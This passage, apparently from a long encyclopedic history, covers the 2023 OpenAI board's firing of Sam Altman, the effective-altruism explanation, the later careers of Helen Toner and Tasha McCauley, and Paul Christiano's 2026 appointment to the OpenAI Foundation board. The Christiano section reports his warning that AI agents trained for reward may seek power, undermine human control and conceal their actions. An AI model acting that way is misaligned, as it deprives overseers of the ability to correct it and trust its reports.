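Toner clearly came to OpenAI's board through the effective altruism movement, but how McCauley got her seat is undocumented. McCauley joined in November 2018, about three years before she became a trustee of Effective Ventures. The blogger behind Astral Codex Ten, who follows effective altruism closely, was unsure how she got the seat, according to a passage preserved in Scene Wiki's *Tasha McCauley*. GovAI describes her as a technology entrepreneur who once ran GeoSim Systems and co-founded Fellow Robots, so OpenAI may simply have wanted her business and technical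 experience.

These jobs and trusteeships show that both women were deeply involved in EA organisations, but not how much of the movement's thinking either accepted. When explaining the firing, both have talked about trust and oversight, not effective altruism.

### How the explanation spread

In October 2023, the month before the firing, when OpenAI executives discussed removing Toner over her policy paper, some thought the company's links to effective altruism were the real problem, the Wall Street Journal reported. After the firing, Chris Lehane, the crisis-communications specialist advising Altman, insisted that effective altruists were behind it.

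Investors and other executives took up the idea in public. Fortune (2023) reported that Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism and said its misapplication could have delayed the benefits of AI. Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wrote that if this was an "EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had destroyed $80 billion of value. ("Decel" is a mocking term for people who want to slow technology down.) Khosla had money at stake, Armstrong was commenting on a possibility, and neither had any evidence of what the directors had discussed.

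Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, compared OpenAI with FTX, which had collapsed a year earlier. He conceded that it was hard to know how much effective altruism had contributed to the firing, though the headline implied a larger role.

The explanation was attractive because the directors would not say what Altman had done, while anyone could look up where Toner and McCauley had worked. FTX had also badly damaged the movement's reputation, so readers were ready to believe that its followers had wrecked another company. And the explanation helped Altman, whether or not Lehane believed it, because if the directors were fanatics, there was less reason to ask whether he had given them false information.

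Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* offered a more careful version of this explanation. OpenAI's board had always mixed people from business with people chosen to represent the public benefit, and the business side had arguably weakened by the time of the firing. After Reid Hoffman and two others left in 2023, Toner and McCauley went from two of six outside directors to two of three, so their votes counted for more.

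### Who wanted Altman gone?

Some evidence supports the EA explanation. Toner had spent most of her career on the risks of AI, and McCauley testified that the board doubted its own oversight just as the stakes for AI safety were about to become much higher. Toner's remark that OpenAI's destruction could be consistent with its mission also suggests that she valued the company mainly as a means of making AI go well. Open Philanthropy had valued it for the same reason in 2017. During the crisis, the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders included two members of Karnofsky's family.

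None of this is specific to effective altruists. OpenAI's Charter put the mission above the company, and every director had a duty to follow it. The talks with Anthropic came after the firing, so they do not show why the board fired Altman.

Sutskever's role is stronger evidence against the theory that effective altruism explains the firing. He had his own reasons for wanting Altman gone, and he based his memos largely on complaints from Murati, who said her complaints were entirely about management.

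Roberts was unsure whether Sutskever counted as an effective altruist. He quoted The Atlantic's account of Sutskever leading OpenAI employees in chants of "Feel the AGI!" and burning a wooden effigy that stood for an AI with the wrong goals. These stories show that Sutskever took the power and danger of AI seriously, but people can do that without being effective altruists. Many people at OpenAI had joined because they thought AI could be enormously useful and dangerous. Commentators who called the firing an EA coup often treated concern about AI risk as if only effective altruists shared it.

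D'Angelo fits the theory even less well. According to the passage on Scene Wiki, he had never explicitly identified with effective altruism or the movement concerned about AI risk. His known reasons to distrust Altman were the Startup Fund and the attempt to get D'Angelo off the board, neither of which had anything to do with philosophy.

The same passage gives a reason to doubt that the EA label predicts how directors behave. Larry Summers, who joined the board when Altman returned, had said that he believed in effective altruism, yet he went on to defend Altman against Toner and McCauley. The blogger added that Summers did not seem especially worried about AI risk, so directors' concern about that risk may have mattered more than their ties to effective altruism.

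Shivon Zilis, who had no known ties to effective altruism, also complained about Altman's communication with the board while she was a director, so a director did not have to be an effective altruist to find it inadequate.

The directors have also consistently given Altman's lack of candour as their reason. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced him, wrote on X that he had asked about the board's reasoning before taking the job, and that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Shear presumably heard this from the directors, so his account adds little independent evidence.

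The WilmerHale review is better evidence, because the board that commissioned it had no reason to protect the old directors' reputations. It found that they had not fired Altman over safety or the pace of development, which counts against the theory that they wanted to slow AI down. Altman's defenders cannot easily cite the review and still call the firing a "decel" coup.

Effective altruism helps explain who was on OpenAI's board. Without Open Philanthropy's grant, Karnofsky would probably not have had a seat to pass on, and someone else might have been in Toner's place in November 2023. Altman's opponents needed every vote they had, so a different director, perhaps one who shared Hoffman's view of what justifies a dismissal, could have kept him in his job. The movement's money may therefore have made the firing possible without being the motive for it.

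### A higher standard of honesty

The best case for a link between the directors' beliefs and their decision is that worry about AI risk made them less willing to tolerate dishonesty. A director who sees OpenAI as an ordinary software company may regard a wrong statement about a safety approval as a management problem, because a flawed product might embarrass the company but can be fixed in the next version. A director who expects that later models could cause a catastrophe will treat the same statement as a warning. If the chief executive is unreliable about small risks, she has no reason to trust him about large ones, and when those arise it may be too late to replace him.

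The directors said they had not fired Altman over safety, but safety could still be the reason his candour mattered so much to them. That would explain why experienced business people such as Hoffman, who looked for the kinds of misconduct that normally end a chief executive's career, found the decision baffling.

McCauley's experience with FTX may also have made her quicker to act on signs of dishonesty in another founder. She spent much of 2023 helping Effective Ventures deal with the company's collapse, after its founder, whom many effective altruists had trusted, turned out to be a fraud. The OpenAI directors never accused Altman of fraud, and McCauley isn't known to have compared the two men.

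A higher standard can explain only part of the firing. The Startup Fund and the alleged lie about McCauley's view of Toner had nothing to do with AI risk, and directors of a bank or a hospital would object to both. The directors' beliefs about AI probably affected the penalty they chose more than the complaints they made.

OpenAI had itself called AI dangerous, so holding Altman to a strict standard was also part of the directors' job. But they should have checked Sutskever's memos just as strictly.

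### What effective altruists thought

The movement did not respond as if it had planned the firing. On 27 November, ten days afterwards, the host of the 80,000 Hours podcast interviewed Nathan Labenz, who had tested an early version of OpenAI's technology for dangerous behaviour and had spoken with board members in 2022. The host said that he had been eager to understand what was really going on, and that an earlier interview with Labenz was one of the first things to help. McCauley was then a trustee of the charity that hosted 80,000 Hours. If even its podcast host was looking for an explanation, the directors had evidently not shared their plans widely within the movement. They may have spoken privately with a few people, but there is no evidence that they did.

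Writers who worry about AI risk disagreed about the directors. Thezvi sided with them over the firing, while *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* was less sympathetic. Both writers judged the directors on their conduct rather than supporting them simply for worrying about AI.

Effective altruists also argued about whether Open Philanthropy should have made the OpenAI grant. One discussion on the movement's forum, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, asked what Karnofsky had achieved as a director. A commenter replied that it is hard to prove any one director's influence, but Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them.

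The commenter also rejected the idea that OpenAI might never have existed without the grant. According to the discussion, Altman had casually invited Open Philanthropy to join in if it liked, rather than selling a board seat to raise money he badly needed. If that is right, the grant did less harm than its critics feared, because OpenAI would have grown without it. But it would also have given Open Philanthropy less leverage, because OpenAI didn't need the money.

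Others were harsher, and some wanted an independent review of the decisions that Karnofsky and Christiano had been involved in. Another argument was that the movement could not disown the directors' actions, because OpenAI had trusted Karnofsky with a seat partly out of respect for effective altruism. That seems fair for Toner's seat, but it is much less fair to blame thousands of people who give to malaria charities for a vote they knew nothing about.

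### What a board seat can do

In 2017 Open Philanthropy planned to judge the partnership by whether its involvement had led to concrete differences in what OpenAI did, and whether OpenAI was becoming a positive force for reducing AI risk. The results are hard to measure, partly because nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done without these directors.

Toner's vote to fire Altman in November 2023 was the most dramatic use of the seat, and it did not achieve what she wanted. Altman returned, Toner and McCauley left, and nobody from their part of the movement remained on the board. Open Philanthropy had hoped that working with OpenAI would make concern about AI risk more respectable, but the firing led investors and journalists to mock that concern. However, the directors obtained an inquiry, and their testimony has since given the public a better idea of how OpenAI was run.

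Part of the trouble was that the board seat kept its formal power but lost practical power as OpenAI grew. A donor of $30 million was important to a charity in 2017, but by 2023 Microsoft had invested $13 billion, more than 400 times as much. Toner still had one vote, as Karnofsky had, but the company now depended on a partner that could hire its staff and supply their computers.

Firing the chief executive is also a clumsy way to make a company safer. The old directors could ask questions, but when they stopped believing the answers, they had few ways to act short of replacing him. Firing him threatened everyone's job and shares. A board that could require one more test, or hold back one model for a month, would ask much less of the people who had to go along with its decision.

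A board seat is still worth having if otherwise nobody on the board would ask about safety. Toner discovered the error about GPT-4's approvals because, unlike an outside critic, she was entitled to ask for the documents. But a director also needs reliable information, colleagues who will back her and some power she can use without destroying the company, and Toner and McCauley had little of any of these.

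### Christiano joins the OpenAI Foundation

On 9 September 2026, OpenAI's charity, by then called the OpenAI Foundation, appointed Paul Christiano to its board. He belonged to the circle around the 2017 grant and had been a candidate for one of the seats the old board could not agree on how to fill.

Christiano has much more technical experience than Toner or McCauley. The OpenAI Foundation noted that he led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI models on people's judgments of their answers. He then founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He has also worked on testing advanced models at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body.

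Christiano (2026) gave his reasons in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, writing that AI could soon cause a permanent and catastrophic loss of human control. He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but warned that these numbers were his own beliefs and did not come from a precise model.

He argued that AI systems may soon be able to do all the work of AI research. Better systems would then produce still better ones, and within six months of full automation, algorithms could improve more than they had in nearly a decade. He thought this could begin in several months or take several years. He also argued that companies train AI agents to collect as much reward as they can, which may teach the agents to seek power, undermine human control and hide what they have done. He thought recent incidents showed that this danger was not just theoretical. If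 both happened together, people would have very little time to correct a problem they did not yet know how to solve.

Christiano did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on course to make this risk acceptable. He joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce the risk considerably if it chose to, by improving its safeguards, slowing down where necessary, and sharing its evidence with others. He added that he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices by joining.

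Christiano's reasoning was close to Open Philanthropy's in 2017. Both feared advanced AI and decided that the best way to make it safer was to work with a company building it. But Christiano knew how the earlier attempt had ended, and the board he was joining had different powers.

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, after year-long reviews by the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Its business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which must consider a public purpose as well as profit. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that the nonprofit board remains the highest decision-making body. The nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, says that it controls the company and owns a large share of it.

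Christiano joined the Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which Zico Kolter chairs. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) said the committee had final authority over the release of new models. The Foundation's announcement says only that the committee governs safety and security practices across OpenAI. If the committee can stop a release, it has the kind of limited power that the directors of 2023 needed, because it could act on a single dangerous model without deciding whether the chief executive should stay.

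According to the Foundation, he will attend the company's board only as an observer, without a vote. An early report, Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026), said that he was joining the boards of both organisations. He can hear what the company's directors discuss, which may help with the shortage of information that frustrated Toner and McCauley.

Critics question how independent the arrangement is. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, which worries groups that monitor AI companies, Inside Philanthropy (2026) reported. Directors who approve a business plan in one role may be reluctant to object to it in the other. Christiano's lack of a company vote helps here, since he will not have to defend decisions he voted for. But he is only one director, and most of the others hold both roles.

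Delaying an important model could also reduce the value of the Foundation's huge stake in the company, leaving the charity with less to give away. A director who puts safety first would have to persuade colleagues that the delay was worth it, and they could sincerely argue that the money would do a great deal of good.

Christiano's government work raises a different concern. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reported criticism that AI companies hire senior officials to influence regulation. The Foundation says that, as a government adviser, Christiano will recuse himself from all model evaluations and everything related to OpenAI. This reduces the conflict of interest, but it also prevents one of the government's most knowledgeable advisers from continuing the work he had been doing there.

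The pressures that reversed the firing remain under the new structure. OpenAI's staff can still leave, and the company still needs investors and enormous amounts of computing power. Even if a safety committee has legal authority, the people who must carry out its decision could refuse, as they did under the old board. They would be more likely to cooperate if the committee gave its reasons early and used its smaller powers first.

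Christiano asked outsiders to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results they can verify, which is sensible given what happened to his predecessors. When Toner joined the board in 2021, Altman welcomed her and praised her emphasis on safety, but two years later he tried to have her removed.

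## What became of their reputations and careers?

Toner and McCauley lost their seats on OpenAI's board in the same deal. Toner now runs the research centre where she worked in November 2023, testifies to Congress and appears often in the press. McCauley has said almost nothing in public on her own, and much less is known about her work.

Both women's reputations were at their lowest in the week of the firing. Investors and executives blamed effective altruism, business-school professors called the board amateurish, and nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed the letter against it. Most of these critics did not know what Altman was alleged to have done. Gizmodo's *The Old OpenAI Board* later described Toner and McCauley as the "first victims" of Altman's return.

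Some critics, including Yoon in the remark about "J.V. people", objected that Toner and McCauley were outsiders. Neither worked at OpenAI or had run a company like it, but a nonprofit board that supervises executives needs some members who don't work for them.

It is harder to tell whether their sex made a difference. Robison's headline in Fortune described Toner as one of "the two female OpenAI board members replaced" but did not claim that she was replaced because she was a woman. Of the two men who voted with them, D'Angelo kept his seat and Sutskever lost his.

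### Toner's rise at CSET

Toner lost her influence over OpenAI when she left its board, but her career continued without interruption. Gizmodo reported that she said on leaving that she would keep working on AI policy, safety and security. She could already do that in her job as CSET's director of strategy and foundational research grants, where she helped set the centre's long-term priorities and led a programme that gave millions of dollars to technical researchers.

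By the summer of 2024, Toner was getting a much friendlier reception. Bloomberg Businessweek profiled her in August under a headline about Washington welcoming her, and the Financial Times published a long interview with her the next day. In September, TIME put her on its list of the 100 most influential people in AI.

Toner became CSET's interim executive director on 2 September 2025, succeeding Dewey Murdick, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025). Joel Hellman, dean of the Georgetown school that houses the centre, said she had been "instrumental in building CSET from the ground up". CSET still called her interim in April 2026, but its staff page, *Helen Toner*, and Georgetown University's *Helen Toner* now list her as executive director.

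Toner, who had been one of six directors at OpenAI, told Fast Company that her new job was leading a team of 50 at CSET. The team includes researchers, operations and external affairs staff, and a data team, which she called the core of how CSET works. Extracts from the interview appear in CSET's *Helen Toner wants to be the people's voice in the AI safety debate*.

These honours show that the firing did not end Toner's career, but they don't show whether the board was right to fire Altman. TIME's list measures influence, and the firing had made her much better known than most people who do her kind of work. She had been at CSET since it opened in 2019 when it promoted her, and Hellman praised her work there. Neither the announcement of her appointment nor her staff biography mentions that she was a director of OpenAI, perhaps because CSET, which calls itself nonpartisan, prefers to stay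 out of the dispute.

### What Toner has argued since

Toner's first big appearances after leaving the board, in 2024, were largely about what AI companies fail to disclose. In 2025 and 2026 she also spoke about national security, China, and attacks that use AI.

In May 2025 Toner testified to a House Judiciary subcommittee. According to CSET, she discussed how to improve security and transparency around frontier AI (the most advanced models) developed in the United States. Transparency had also been central to her Senate testimony the year before. Security was a natural addition because a company can be open about its tests and still fail to protect its model from theft.

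On 22 April 2026 Toner testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The hearing was about the theft of American AI technology, according to PulseAugur (2026), a website that publishes machine-written summaries of AI news. She recommended sharing threat intelligence and monitoring misuse of AI models, and stressed that the United States needed to keep its technological lead. Around the same time she commented in the South China Morning Post on distillation, a technique in which a company trains its model on a stronger model's answers. American officials worried that Chinese companies were using it to copy American systems.

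This testimony is hard to reconcile with the accusation that Toner wanted to slow AI down, since someone whose main aim was to hold American companies back would be unlikely to urge senators to protect their lead. But anyone who runs a security research centre in Washington has good reason to emphasise American leadership, and a person can want both a lead and more caution. Her testimony is therefore stronger evidence against the cruder versions of the accusation than against the idea that she is more cautious than Altman.

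Toner has continued to warn about AI. In January 2026 CSET published the results of a workshop on AI companies using their own systems to speed up research, so that each generation of AI helps build the next. That summer, she argued in *Fortune* that an AI-driven cyberattack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, had exposed a major blind spot in AI policy. In August she spoke on the Australian Broadcasting Corporation's *7.30* about concerns that AI's abilities are advancing faster than the safeguards.

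Toner has said less about OpenAI, at least in the appearances that CSET lists. CSET's short descriptions of her work in 2026 mention Anthropic four times and never mention OpenAI. Two concern Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of AI, one a government intervention involving the company's models, and one its strategy of building advanced AI while presenting itself as a leader in safety. Journalists choose what they ask about, and she may have talked about OpenAI in some of those interviews. Still, her Senate testimony was on another subject, even though The New Yorker had published its investigation of Altman only weeks earlier and the Musk trial was about to begin.

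Toner's choice of subjects probably helped her reputation. If she had spent three years repeating her accusations against Altman, people could easily have dismissed her as a former director with a grudge. Taylor hinted at such a grudge in May 2024, when he said he was disappointed that she kept returning to the issue.

### McCauley's silence

Gizmodo noted that McCauley said even less than Toner when the two left the board. Since then, her known public statements about OpenAI have all been joint or under oath. She signed the March 2024 statement and the article in The Economist with Toner, and she gave a deposition for Musk's lawsuit. Unlike Toner, she did not give a long interview of her own.

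McCauley's two documented later positions are the Effective Ventures trusteeship, which she gave up in early 2024, and a seat on GovAI's board alongside Toner. People who work on AI governance evidently did not see the events at OpenAI as a reason to keep either woman off a board. But GovAI had links with both before the firing, so this is weak evidence of how strangers see them.

It is unclear what other work McCauley has done since November 2023. She was a technology entrepreneur before she joined OpenAI's board, and there is often little public record of the work of people who run or advise private companies. She also hasn't publicly explained why she says so little. She may want privacy, be following legal advice, or think Toner has already said what needed saying.

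Commentators in 2023 usually wrote about McCauley and Toner as a pair, and because Toner did most of the talking afterwards, readers often had no separate account from McCauley to judge. That began to change only in 2026, when lawyers played her deposition at the trial. In it, she addressed questions that Toner could not have answered for her, such as whether she had really wanted Toner to leave the board.

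### Who changed their minds?

Most people have probably never had an opinion of Toner or McCauley, since few potential jurors at the Musk trial knew anything even about Altman. Their reputations depend mostly on people who work in AI, invest in it or write about it.

People in that smaller group had three main occasions to reconsider. The first was the week of the firing, when almost everyone had to take sides without knowing the facts. The second was May 2024, when Toner and McCauley made their specific charges just after Leike resigned and the public learned of OpenAI's restrictive exit agreements. The third was April and May 2026, when The New Yorker's investigation and the Musk trial supported several of those charges with documents and sworn testimony.

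The people closest to the firing reacted as follows.

| Person | November 2023 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | Voted for the firing, then signed the letter against the board and apologised | Called the process rushed, but stood by his accusations against Altman in 2025 and 2026 |
| Mira Murati | Gave Sutskever evidence, then backed Altman's return | Testified that Altman undermined her, and that the board's process could not be trusted |
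| Adam D'Angelo | Voted for the firing | Was on the board that unanimously endorsed Altman in March 2024 |
| Satya Nadella | Offered jobs to Altman and OpenAI's staff | Called the episode "amateur city" at the trial |
| Sam Altman | Demanded that the directors who had fired him resign | Regretted how he had treated a former director, but told the jury that the firing felt like a betrayal |

Sutskever and Murati now support part of what Toner and McCauley said about Altman, but have not come to agree with how the two directors handled his dismissal. Sutskever's position changed the most, since he had once supported removing Toner.

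Nadella and Taylor have hardly changed their views. Nadella had a large investment to protect in 2023 and was still unimpressed in 2026. Taylor rejected Toner and McCauley's claims in 2024 and testified in OpenAI's defence in 2026. Both have worked closely with Altman since the firing, so they have seen more of him than most critics but also have more reason to defend him.

Paul Graham's view of Altman is less clear. He has publicly denied that Y Combinator fired Altman, but his defence of Altman in April 2026 was lukewarm. The reporting may have made him less enthusiastic, or he may have had doubts all along, since The New Yorker reported that he was harsher in private.

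After Hagey published her account of the events, thezvi, who sided with the directors, still argued that Altman deserved to be fired. He criticised the board for explaining itself so badly, a view close to that of many of its opponents.

The later evidence has therefore changed opinions of Altman more than of Toner and McCauley. Someone who reads the testimony may well decide that they had good reason to distrust him and still think they botched the firing. In November 2023, critics tended to assume that if the directors had acted clumsily, their reasons must be bad too.

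### Two books

Two books about OpenAI came out in the spring of 2025. Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* is a biography of Altman. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* covers the company and the wider industry, which she compares to the colonial empires of the nineteenth century.

Hagey portrays Toner and McCauley as directors who uncovered problems, such as the missing GPT-4 approvals and the release in India. This is more flattering than their portrayal in November 2023, when they were often described as ideologues who did not understand the business. But Hagey also describes how the board failed to win over executives and staff.

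Hao interviewed about 300 people, and her book is the broader and more critical of the two. It covers Altman's removal and return as one episode in a story about who holds power over AI, and also describes the low-paid workers in Kenya who sorted disturbing material for OpenAI's models. OpenAI declined to cooperate with Hao, and Altman publicly criticised the book. It won the National Book Critics Circle's 2025 award for nonfiction.

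Hao and Hagey used most of the same sources. Where their books agree about the boardroom, they may be repeating the same people's memories, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

### On screen

The firing is also the subject of a film, Luca Guadagnino's comedy-drama *Artificial*, with Andrew Garfield as Altman. It premiered at the New York Film Festival on 5 October 2026. Amazon had dropped the film that summer without giving a reason, shortly after agreeing a large deal with OpenAI. The distributor Neon bought it and will release it in American cinemas at Christmas.

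Some effective altruists were nervous about *Artificial* before anyone had seen it. *EA needs organic optics not no optics*, a post on the movement's forum, predicted that *Artificial* would focus on the five days of the firing and would inevitably portray the movement and AI-safety campaigners. The post also expressed concern about a forthcoming Netflix series on FTX. It argued that comedy reaches people who would never read about AI policy, and that a run of unflattering portrayals could make all of the movement's future work harder.

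The early reviews suggest Altman has more to fear from the film. The A.V. Club's *Artificial doesn’t pull punches in its scathingly comic look at OpenAI’s origins* (2026) describes Garfield's Altman as a manipulative "Bond villain" and says the film sides with people who worry about safety, such as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. In *In 'Artificial,' Luca Guadagnino Thinks We Are All Pretty Much Screwed*, Ryan (2026) compares the character to the crooked stockbroker in *The Wolf of Wall Street*. Ryan has a personal grievance against OpenAI, because he believes it is the reason he no longer has a full-time job.

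The film's central figure is Sutskever, played by Yura Borisov. The A.V. Club describes him as so earnest that he cannot lie, and as the man who has to stand up to Altman at the risk of destroying the company. Making him central makes dramatic sense, because he was Altman's colleague and changed his mind, and it fits the evidence that he did more than anyone else to bring about the firing. But the film invents his innocence, or at least simplifies him, since the real Sutskever testified that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year.

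Another screenwriter, Quinn Spicker, made Toner the protagonist instead. Sloan Science & Film's *God Makers* summarizes his script as a true story in which an "academic researcher" takes on a "tech-industrialist" over the future of AI. That reduces a decision by four directors to a conflict between two people and gives Toner a bigger part than the evidence supports. Altman's supporters simplified the events in much the same way in 2023, with Toner as the villain.

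Neither Toner nor McCauley is known to have commented publicly on *Artificial* or on Spicker's script.
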